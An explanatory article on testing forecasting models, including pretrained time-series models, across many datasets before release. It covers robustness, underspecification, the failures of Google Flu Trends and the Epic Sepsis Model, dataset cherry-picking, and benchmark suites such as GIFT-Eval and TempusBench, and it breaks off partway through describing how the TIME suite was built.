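# Testing forecasting models on varied datasets before release

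## What is being tested, and why on many datasets

A forecasting model uses past measurements of a quantity to estimate future ones. Grid operators use these models to plan how much electricity to generate, and retailers use them to decide how much stock to order. A model that did well on the data its developers had may do badly on other data, so developers and buyers often test it on a varied collection of datasets before anyone relies on it. The collection and its scoring rules are called a test suite. It is used to find where the model fails and whether it recovers once it receives new information.

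### A forecasting task

A bakery records how many bagels it sells each day. This record is a time series, a sequence of measurements ordered in time. On Sunday evening the baker wants a forecast for each day of the coming week. Sunday evening is the forecast origin, and the forecast may use only what the baker knew by then. The horizon is seven steps, one per day.

Sales depend on more than past sales, and the other variables a model can use are called its covariates. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by when their values become available. The shop's location never changes. The promotion calendar already covers next week, so the model can take Thursday's discount into account. But on Sunday the baker has only a forecast of Thursday's weather. In the chapter *Forecasting competitions* of their textbook on demand forecasting, Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen warn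 that a test which supplies the actual weather will make a model look better than it will be in production.

A point forecast is a single number per day, say 500 bagels on Monday. A probabilistic forecast also describes how far sales may differ from that number, often through quantiles, such as a 90% quantile that sales should stay below nine times in ten. Another chapter of the textbook, *Choice under uncertainty*, shows why a baker needs this. Demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, so it falls between roughly 340 and 660 on 95% of days. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, so each unsold bagel loses 10 cents and each missed sale loses $1.40 in profit. The best stock level covers demand with probability 1.40 / (1.40 + 0.10), about 93%. If demand follows a normal distribution, that means baking 618 bagels, whereas baking only the 500 in the point forecast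 would leave the baker short on half of all days.

Testers judge a forecast by comparing it with a simple baseline, usually the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. With a weekly cycle, the forecast for next Wednesday's sales is last Wednesday's sales. Simple baselines are harder to beat than they look. The chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a study by Morlidge of several businesses, in which half of the forecasts were no better than repeating the latest observation. A model's relative error is its error divided by the baseline's error on the same task. If the seasonal naive forecast misses by 40 bagels a day on average and the model misses by 30, the relative error is 0.75. The division also removes the units, so testers can compare errors measured in bagels with errors measured in megawatts.

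### Fitted models and pretrained forecasters

Until recently, forecasters usually built a separate model for each dataset. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes how they choose a model, estimate its parameters from the available series, and estimate them again as new data arrive. Nobody expects a model fitted to a bakery's sales to forecast river levels, so the natural test is to hold back the last few months of sales, forecast them from the earlier months, and compare the forecasts with the actual sales.

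A pretrained forecaster, called a time series foundation model in the literature, is instead trained once on a large and mixed collection of series. The baker then gives it the bakery's sales history as input and gets a forecast without changing the model's parameters. This is called zero-shot forecasting. Strictly, the term also requires that the bakery's data was not used in the original training, which Chen and Wang treat as a separate question for the evaluation to settle.

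Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, count 22 such models published at leading machine learning venues since 2023. The newest include TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0, which led one public leaderboard at the time of the comparison in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). These models often forecast more accurately than the methods they replace. In a July 2026 snapshot of the GIFT-Eval suite, Chen and Wang report an average relative error of 0.912 for Auto-ARIMA, a classical statistical method fitted to each series, and 0.485 for Chronos-2 used zero-shot.

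The developer of a pretrained forecaster releases one set of parameters for bakeries, rivers and data centres alike, and will never see most of the series that users feed into it. Accuracy on one series is weak evidence of accuracy on another. Among five pretrained forecasters tested in *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), Chronos-2 had the lowest error on the bitcoin series, TiRex on the Potomac series and TimesFM-2.5 on the earthquake series. Moirai-2.0 did best on the wave data, with little more than a third of the runner-up's error, but its error on the Potomac series was 45% higher than TiRex's.

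With a short list of datasets, researchers can also choose ones that make their model look good. Meyer and colleagues cite an analysis by Roque and colleagues in which carefully choosing just four test datasets could make 46% of the compared models look like the best available. Tests of pretrained forecasters have therefore moved from long histories of single datasets to large numbers of different ones, which Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) call a shift from "dataset-centric" to "task-centric" evaluation.

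### Brittleness, robustness and adaptability

Suppose a rival opens across the street and the bakery's sales fall by a third. The new sales data now differ from the data used to train the model, which is called a distribution shift. A tester can measure the model's average error before the shift (E_before), after the shift with the model unchanged (E_after), and after adapting the model to the new setting (E_adapted). The tester can adapt the model by giving it recent sales or an extra covariate, or by training it further on data from the new setting (fine-tuning).

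Robustness is how well the unaltered model keeps its accuracy, measured by the ratio E_after / E_before, where a value near 1 is good. Adaptability is how much accuracy the model gains from the new material, measured by E_after − E_adapted. Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy under a change that users could reasonably expect. The tester should define "large" and list the expected changes in advance, because a strange enough change will make any model fail. The bakery's list should include a new competitor and a broken till that loses two days of records.

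The following invented numbers show two models that start out equally accurate.

| Average error, bagels per day | E_before | E_after | E_adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Model B | 30 | 60 | 32 |

Model A is robust but not adaptable, because its error rises by only 10% but new data don't reduce it. Model B's error doubles, which makes it brittle under any threshold below 100%, but it is adaptable, because new data remove 28 of the 30 bagels of added error. Which model is better for the bakery depends on how long the new data take to arrive. B's daily error is 27 bagels larger than A's until then and one bagel smaller afterwards, so B needs 27 days with the new data to make up for each day of waiting.

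Relative error can hide brittleness. Suppose the seasonal naive forecast missed by 40 bagels before the rival opened and by 100 in the two weeks after. Model B's relative error then falls from 0.75 to 0.60, even though its actual error doubles from 30 bagels to 60. A test of brittleness therefore also has to report errors on a fixed scale.

A model can also adapt to new data without being retrained, so it can be hard to distinguish an unaltered model from an adapted one. The seasonal naive forecast has no parameters to retrain, yet by the second week it repeats the first week's lower sales and is roughly right again. *Low-hanging fruit* notes that such quick reactions in the plain naive forecast, a close relative, can be called "high adaptivity" and welcomed, or "high variance" and considered a fault, because the forecast follows a chance fluctuation just as fast. *t0* (2026) points out that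 earlier models needed refitting whenever the distribution shifted. A pretrained forecaster can instead respond to a shift through the sales history in its input, with its parameters fixed. A tester has to state whether that input already contained sales from after the rival opened, because this determines whether the response counts towards robustness or adaptability.

Experiments on real data suggest that a forecasting model can be accurate without further training yet gain little from it. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), zero-shot forecasters beat fully trained classical methods on 18 of 30 datasets, although the comparison used the best pretrained model for each dataset, which overstates how well any single model would do. A low-compute form of fine-tuning then improved on zero-shot accuracy by a median of only 0.6%. It helped by more than 5% on 3 datasets and hurt by more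 than 5% on 11. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) found instead that fine-tuning improved accuracy consistently. Given this disagreement, the gain from fine-tuning probably depends on the training procedure and the dataset as well as the model.

### From varied tests to use

Testers can't test a model on the conditions it will meet next year, but they can use the differences among their existing datasets as a stand-in for the unknown differences between those datasets and future ones. If a model forecasts electricity demand, hospital admissions and web traffic well, even though they have little in common, that is some reason to expect it to forecast an unfamiliar series well.

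*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this inference for machine learning in general. Let each setting e, here a dataset, be a random draw from a distribution Q over all possible settings, and let R^e(f) be the expected error of model f in that setting. Since e is random, so is the error. We can summarize the error by its average over Q, its maximum, or a quantile, which is the smallest t such that Pr(R^e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α. With α = 0.9, the model's error is at most t in at least 90% of settings. Eastwood and colleagues use the quantile to train models, but the same framework applies to a test suite, whose datasets are a sample from Q and whose scores are a sample of errors.

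So the number of datasets matters separately from the amount of data in each. In their main theorem, more data per setting improves the estimate of the errors in those settings, but a better estimate of how errors vary across Q requires more settings. For example, adding a thousand shops from one bakery chain does not show how a model performs in a second industry. A model that fails on none of 20 independently drawn datasets could still, at 95% confidence, fail in up to 14% of settings. With 100 datasets, the figure drops to 3%. Real suites give a weaker guarantee because many of their datasets share a source or a time period and so are not independent.

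The average over a suite can also hide the failures the test was meant to find. *Forecasting competitions* points out that two methods may have similar average errors even though one fails badly in some circumstances, and that rare but spectacular failures can make users lose trust in a forecasting system. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) therefore judged models by their worst result across simulated regimes as well as by their average. Of five pretrained forecasters, only TimesFM-3 had a bounded worst case, and only for horizons of up to 24 monthly steps.

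All of this assumes that the conditions to come resemble the suite or, in the formal version, come from the same Q. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Eastwood and colleagues note, generalizing to arbitrary settings is impossible. But suite builders mostly use public datasets, and no one draws them at random from the world's forecasting problems. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a contest built on the 2016 sales of ten US grocery stores. Its results need not hold for a Chinese grocer in the same year, or for another American one in 2021. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) records that practitioners doubted whether even a set of 100,000 series represented business forecasting.

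Testing on many datasets only partly solves the problem of narrow tests. A contest on one company's data can closely reproduce that company's situation but reveal little about others. Makridakis and colleagues observe that a broad contest usually picks its winner by average performance, and that winner may not suit every domain in the set. Shchur and colleagues resample their tasks many times and recompute the comparisons to check how far their conclusions depend on the mix of tasks. This guards against a ranking that depends on a few tasks, but it cannot show how a model would perform on a kind of data the suite lacks.

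### Test collections since 1982

Testing on many series is much older than pretrained models. In 1979 Makridakis and Hibon published a comparison in which simple methods performed well compared with more complex ones. A public contest followed in 1981, with seven invited participants. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues reported its results for 24 methods on up to 1,001 series in *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods*. According to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page, combinations of methods did better on average than the methods they combined, and the ranking changed with the accuracy measure. In 1983 the statistician Paul Newbold objected to using a single competition to settle such a complex issue.

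The later M competitions, named after Makridakis, grew to 3,003 series in M3 and 100,000 in M4 (2018). *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) credits the variety of M1, M3 and M4 with identifying methods that are robust across settings, while M5 concentrated on retail and M6 on finance. The collections in M1, M3 and M4 consisted mostly of unrelated single series, which suited models fitted to one series at a time. Many winning entries were by then training one model across all the series in a dataset, so Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2021) assembled 20 datasets of related series in *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* to test such models.

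Pretrained forecasters led to many new benchmark suites. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) lists nine benchmarking efforts from October 2023 to April 2026, including GIFT-Eval in October 2024, fev-bench in September 2025 and TIME in February 2026. Much of the data is older than the suites. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) took many datasets from the Monash archive, while Qiao and colleagues built TIME from 50 datasets that earlier suites had rarely or never used.

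## How a model passes one test and fails under other conditions

A good score on the held-back months of a single dataset shows that the model works while conditions stay as they were, but the model may still rely on a pattern that happened to hold throughout the dataset and could stop holding later.

### Two models with the same score

A shop sells 100 units on an ordinary day and 150 on a promotion day, and for two years it has run promotions every Saturday and on no other day. Model A has learned the weekday, so it forecasts 150 on Saturdays and 100 on other days. Model B has learned the promotion flag, a covariate that equals 1 on promotion days and 0 otherwise. The tester holds back the last three months, and both models forecast them with zero error. Holding back a whole year or adding fifty branches with the same promotion calendar would give the same result, because Saturdays and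 promotion days would still be the same days.

Then the shop moves its promotions to Wednesdays, and the extra sales move with them.

| After the move | Actual sales | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Saturday | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Each other day | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Model A is now wrong by 50 units on two days a week, a mean error of about 14.3 units a day (100/7), while B stays exact. But the original data gave no reason to prefer B. If the extra 50 sales had come from people who like to shop on Saturdays, A would have stayed exact after the same move and B would have had the mean error of 14.3. To choose between them, the tester needs either knowledge of the business or data in which promotions fall on other days.

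Many models fall between A and B. The forecast 100 + a × Saturday + b × promotion fits the old data perfectly whenever a + b = 50. After the move, it misses by a units on both Wednesday and Saturday (for a between 0 and 50), so its mean error is 2a/7. Suppose the developer fits a and b by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps that reduce the error. If both start at 0, they end at 25, because the two variables are identical in the old data, and the later mean error is 7.1. If a starts at 50 and b at 0, the error on the old data is already zero, so neither value changes, and the later mean error is 14.3. The starting values therefore determine the size of the later error, even though the held-out score is perfect in both cases.

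Data from a second retailer whose promotions fall on different days each week would reveal the fault in model A, but only if the tester runs A on it unchanged. If the tester refits the model to that data, the new version will learn to use the promotion flag and the fault in A will go unnoticed. The tester could also move the promotions in the test data to other days, if there is good reason to believe sales would have shifted with them.

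### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models whose expected error on the training distribution is close to the lowest achievable. A test on held-out data from that distribution can show that a model is one of these, but they may behave very differently on data from another distribution. Arbitrary details of training determine which of them the developer gets.

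Underspecification differs from a failure in which the wrong model scores best on the available data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model on that data had to use it. They call this a structural failure, which affects every well-trained model in much the same way, and avoiding it means giving up some held-out accuracy. With underspecification, a sound model with an equally good held-out score exists, such as model B, but the developer may not end up with it.

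Their forecasting example is a simulated epidemic. It uses a standard model that divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S, dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D, dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from the early data. Infections grow at 0.25 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 and when β = 0.3 and D = 20. Both versions would pass a test on held-out days from the first weeks, but under the equations infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and 53% in the second. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two fits to identical early data gave peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value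 of D determined which forecast the fit produced. They simulated the data with the same equations they fitted, so the wrong choice of model can't explain the result. Epidemiologists narrow the range with outside evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

For large neural networks nobody can write down the set F*, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They trained the same model several times, changing only minor details such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters. They confirmed that the copies did equally well on held-out data, then tested them under changed conditions. One model used the records of 703,782 US patients to predict whether a hospital patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Its 15 copies scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the held-out accuracy measure. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed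 blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Accuracy fell and varied more between copies. Two copies that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients and times. A version trained without the time of day was just as accurate on the held-out data, so the model could have reached that accuracy without relying on the hospital's routine.

The effect also appeared in other fields. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated photographs. Among 1,000 versions of a genetic predictor of eye pressure, accuracy in a British test population had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with accuracy in a non-British one. In tests of language models, a copy's result on one kind of changed input usually did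 little to predict its result on another, which is a reason to include many kinds of change in a test suite.

Held-out accuracy can still separate a weak model from a much stronger one, even if it can't rank models that are nearly equal. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger image models trained on more data improved under changed conditions roughly in step with their held-out accuracy. Some of the effects were also small. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, a more natural change than pixelation, the spread among copies was only two to five times the spread on the ordinary test. When the researchers compared a skin-condition classifier across skin types, sampling noise could account for the variation in three of the four groups they tested.

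There is less evidence on forecasting, since the epidemic was simulated and the kidney model predicted a clinical risk, but the practical advice still applies. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a test result for one trained copy can't be extended to every model of the same design. Testers of a pretrained forecaster should therefore use the exact parameters that users will get and repeat the tests when the developer retrains it.

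### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to track flu in the United States. It estimated the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, compiles this percentage from doctors' reports, and Flu Trends gave its estimate one to two weeks before the CDC's figure came out. An estimate of the present like this is strictly a nowcast rather than a forecast.

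*Social media*, an overview of tools for tracking outbreaks, describes how Google built the system. Its engineers compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's figures and combined the 45 that matched best. Early reports put its agreement with the CDC at 97%. However, the engineers had only 1,152 data points to match, so many unrelated searches could fit them. Searches about high school basketball, for example, fitted because they also rise every winter, and the engineers removed them by hand.

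Flu Trends first failed in 2009, when a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread outside the normal season. It missed the first wave, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. In September Google introduced a new version, built with data from the start of the pandemic according to *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). The new version tracked the second wave better. But between August 2011 and September 2013, Flu Trends' estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The errors were worst in the winter of 2012–13, when it at one point estimated more than twice the CDC's level of flu and placed the peak three weeks late.

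News coverage of flu may have prompted healthy people to search for it in 2012–13, but it can't easily explain two years of overestimates. Google had also changed its search engine, reporting in 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches and in 2012 that it had begun to list possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever. Both changes probably increased flu-related searching by people without flu. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 searches the model used and outsiders couldn't rerun it.

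Flu Trends was also less accurate than a simple estimate based on the CDC's figures from earlier weeks and the time of year. Its mean absolute error was 0.49 percentage points, against 0.31 for the simple estimate. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) object that most such comparisons used the CDC's final figures. At the time, officials have only a first release based on partial reports, which the CDC revises for weeks. Kandula and Shaman therefore measured the errors of both Flu Trends and the first release against the final figures. The mean squared error of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of the first release outside 2012–13, and 33 times that of the first release in 2012–13.

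Kandula and Shaman also showed that a modest correction would have removed most of the error in 2012–13. Each week they fitted a standard regression to recent CDC and Flu Trends figures and used it to adjust the newest Flu Trends estimate. The mean squared error fell from 5.75 to 0.62 in 2012–13 and by 44% in the other seasons. However, they designed the correction after the failure was known, which makes success easier, and in 2012–13 a one-week forecast from the CDC's early figures alone had a lower error, 0.43. The best-known critics of Flu Trends, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), did not reject search data. In their reply to other researchers, *Twitter*, they wrote that the problems with Flu Trends were not inherent to the field.

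A test on flu outside winter, such as in tropical countries, could have exposed the 2009 fault before release. Adding more US regions or more ordinary winters would not have helped, because flu and winter coincide in all of them, just as promotions and Saturdays did in the shop. The later fault is harder to catch in advance, because no dataset available in 2008 contained the search engine's changes of 2011 and 2012. At best, a test across earlier redesigns of the search page might have shown that the estimates were sensitive to such changes. Otherwise, only continued comparison with new CDC figures could reveal the drift.

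Google revised the model in 2013 and 2014. It stopped publishing estimates in 2015 and opened its search data to researchers instead. Kandula and Shaman report that their own search-based estimates had no large errors in the 2017–18 and 2018–19 flu seasons, although both seasons were unusually large and long.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

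Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

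Much of the gap came from how sepsis was defined and timed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference to these choices and did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

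Epic replied, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning a hospital would do first. It said that a higher alert threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, and that the hospital might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Epic is right that the threshold affects the number of alerts, but the AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, so changing it wouldn't alter the 0.63. Epic made a better argument in September 2021, when it pointed to an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. An alert can help patients even if the model behind it ranks them poorly, so accuracy and benefit need separate tests.

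A later Michigan study of 77,000 hospitalized adults tested how timing affected the model's performance. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted its scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was partly detecting doctors' suspicion through the tests and treatments they ordered. This failure is structural, like the one involving surgical ink. Such orders predict a later diagnosis, so training the model again with another random seed would not have helped.

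Epic could have exposed this fault before release by scoring only the predictions in its existing data that were made before clinicians acted. Testing the model at a hundred more hospitals could have produced the same inflated result if onset was still defined as the time the clinician responded.

Testing at more hospitals would also have shown that accuracy varied greatly from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations of the first version. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Testers could not have had COVID-19 data in 2018, but testing on patients from a severe flu season might have given some warning.

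Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and hospitals can now train the model on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis), so the revision seems to have fixed most of the timing fault.

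Results still differed between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. All four systems had first trained the model on local data, so the study didn't test how it performs without that step. Wong and colleagues also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the patients met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable.

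Clinicians at those four systems could see the alerts, and an alert may prompt orders that later count as evidence of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the new version silently on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the consensus definition, it did not fall when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. That was a much larger drop than Wong and colleagues had found. The two teams handled the cut-off differently, and the patients who remained in the analysis may also have differed, so it is still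 unclear how well the new version anticipates doctors' suspicion of sepsis.

According to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organizations were still using the first.

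## Choosing the datasets

A dataset improves a test suite only if it differs from the suite's existing datasets in a way that affects forecasts. In the shop example, data from a second retailer with a different promotion calendar would expose the faulty model, but data from fifty more branches with the same calendar would not. Suite builders use both labels and measurements to describe such differences.

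### What should vary

The usual labels for datasets are domain, sampling frequency and length. The domain is the field the data come from, such as energy or health care. The sampling frequency determines which cycles appear in the data. Hourly electricity demand repeats every 24 steps (daily) and every 168 steps (weekly), while yearly totals show neither cycle. Length determines how much history the model gets, and a product launched last month has almost none.

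Labels are easy to assign but reveal little about the shape of a series. Electricity demand moves smoothly and electricity prices jump, though both belong to the energy domain. Bakery sales and hospital admissions come from different domains but may share a weekly cycle. Several suites therefore also measure the structure of each series. They first split it into a slowly changing trend T, a repeating seasonal part S and a remainder R, and then compute:

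trend strength = max(0, 1 − Var(R) / Var(T + R))

seasonal strength = max(0, 1 − Var(R) / Var(S + R))

Suppose the bakery's sales have a trend with variance 900, a weekly cycle with variance 2,700 and a remainder with variance 300, all uncorrelated. The trend strength is 1 − 300/1,200 = 0.75 and the seasonal strength is 1 − 300/3,000 = 0.9.

Spectral entropy measures how hard a series is to forecast. If the series is written as a sum of waves, its spectral entropy is −∫ f(λ) log f(λ) dλ, where f(λ) is the density of the variance at frequency λ. A clean weekly cycle has low entropy because its variance is concentrated in a few waves, while random noise has high entropy because its variance is spread evenly. A series is stationary if its average level and variability do not change over time. Bakery sales that keep drifting upwards are non-stationary.

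A series' trend, seasonality and entropy vary partly with its domain and how often it is recorded. In *GIFT-Eval*, economic and financial series have the strongest trends, and transport series have the weakest trends and the highest entropy. Data recorded every few seconds or minutes have the weakest seasonality. Another economics dataset will therefore probably add more series with strong trends, and the suite may already have plenty of those.

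### How the choice of datasets can decide the winner

New forecasting models usually come with results on only three to six datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much freedom this gives a researcher who wants a particular model to win. They ran seven classical methods and six neural networks on 13 datasets (their table lists 14). They then ranked the models on every possible subset of a given size, such as the 715 subsets of four datasets, and counted a model as a possible winner if it came first on at least one subset of that size.

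| Datasets chosen | Models that could rank first | Models that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| 4 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

Roque and colleagues estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Even with six, ten of the 13 models they compared could still rank in the top three, depending on which six were chosen.

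The percentages in the table measure the opportunity to choose four datasets on which a given model comes first. A model that comes first on one of the 715 subsets counts as much as a model that comes first on 500, so the percentages do not give the chance that an honest choice of four datasets picks the wrong winner. They do show that a reader can learn little from a first place on four datasets without knowing how the researcher chose them.

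Choosing favourable datasets helps erratic models most. Informer and TCN, both neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet a researcher could still present Informer as the best model on up to five datasets, and TCN on six. ETS, a classical smoothing method, shared the best median rank with the neural network NHITS and varied less. Roque and colleagues conclude that classical methods are less sensitive to the choice of data. However, nine of the 14 datasets in their table contain monthly, quarterly or yearly series, which have long suited classical methods. More hourly data might have weakened this result. They also tested no pretrained forecasters.

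### What GIFT-Eval contains

Researchers at Salesforce, a business software company, built GIFT-Eval to replace such short lists. Its test data consist of 144,246 series from seven domains, recorded at ten frequencies ranging from every ten seconds to yearly. The paper reports 23 datasets and Salesforce's blog reports 28 for the same number of series, presumably because the data are divided differently in each.

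The suite scores models on 97 configurations, each combining a dataset, a frequency and a horizon. A domain's weight varies greatly depending on what one counts. The last column of the table below follows from the fractions in the average ranks that *GIFT-Eval* reports for each domain.

| Domain | Share of series | Share of data points | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 69.3% | 16.0% | 6 |
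| Nature | 22.6% | 2.0% | 15 |
| Sales | 2.6% | 0.4% | 4 |
| Web and cloud computing | 2.4% | 10.5% | 20 |
| Energy | 1.4% | 46.9% | 32 |
| Transport | 0.9% | 24.1% | 15 |
| Health care | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5 |

Economics and finance supplies more than two thirds of the series but only 6% of the configurations. Almost all of those series appear to come from the M4 competition, whose 48,000 monthly series make up a single configuration. Energy has a third of the configurations, so improving energy forecasts helps the overall score more than improving sales and health care forecasts together.

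Covering several domains exposed weaknesses. In the original 2024 comparison, pretrained models led in most domains, but on web and cloud data the best of them had an average rank of 8.35, compared with 3.95 for PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. The pretrained models may have struggled because series in this domain switch between calm and volatile periods, but they may also have been trained on too few such series. An average over the domain can't separate the two explanations.

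GIFT-Eval also has a paired training corpus of 88 other datasets, with 4.5 million series and about 230 billion data points. A developer who trains only on this corpus knows that the test datasets are new to the model, but they may still resemble the training data. The corpus contains data from the M1 and M3 competitions while the test contains data from M4, and both include city traffic data from LibCity. A good score is therefore better evidence of how well the model will forecast a new traffic dataset than of how well it will forecast data from a field missing from both. Two climate collections supply about 201 billion of the corpus's data points if every variable counts separately, although a developer can correct for this imbalance by sampling from them less often.

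### TempusBench's criticisms of earlier suites

Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026), in *TempusBench*, make four criticisms of GIFT-Eval and its predecessors:

1. The suites reuse old datasets such as M3 and M4. Many of these lack basic information such as variable names, and developers have often trained on them.
2. The suites sort tasks by domain, frequency, horizon and number of variables, and neglect properties such as seasonality and stationarity.
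3. They have no common procedure for tuning models, which is unfair to older methods that depend heavily on their settings.
4. They reduce the results to error scores and lack tools for looking at the forecasts themselves.

The second criticism is half right. GIFT-Eval measured trend and seasonality to describe the data, but did not break down the scores by them. The third is also only partly right, since GIFT-Eval tried 15 settings for each neural network on each configuration. But it limited classical methods to 1,000 data points per series, and if a method needed more than a day for a dataset, it replaced the method's result with that of the seasonal naive forecast. If the same rules applied to the 2026 snapshot cited earlier, they may account for some of the gap between Auto-ARIMA and Chronos-2.

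TempusBench has 73 datasets that its builders describe as new, and a longer list of categories. One dataset contains annual US economic data with 48 time steps, and another contains minute-by-minute Indian stock data with 400,271. Some categories cover data that other suites tend to avoid, such as noisy or sparse series, series with measurement errors, counts, and binary variables.

The weakness of this design is that Goktas and colleagues mostly use one dataset per category. Their non-stationary task for single series, for example, uses the number of software jobs advertised on Indeed. If a model does badly on it, the cause could be the drifting level, the daily frequency or something particular to the job market. Some datasets also represent two categories, such as the Madrid air pollution data, which are used for both hourly and cyclical series. Not all the data are new, since Goktas and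 colleagues credit the electricity data in one task to a 2018 study.

### How Qiao and colleagues built TIME

Qiao and colleagues took the data for TIME from government portals, open repositories, forecasting competitions, and industrial and academic partners. They kept series with valid timestamps and a regular frequency, and dropped those too short for their frequency. They also removed variables irrelevant to the application. Then they inspected plots and excluded series that were constant or had too many gaps, though they sometimes kept a good stretch of an otherwise bad series.

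A program then checked the remaining data in five steps:

1. It inserts missing timestamps and moves misaligned ones to the nearest regular time.
2. It flags series that are too short, have too many missing values or barely change. A series barely changes if its five most common values make up at least half of all observations, or if its values are otherwise concentrated on very few numbers.
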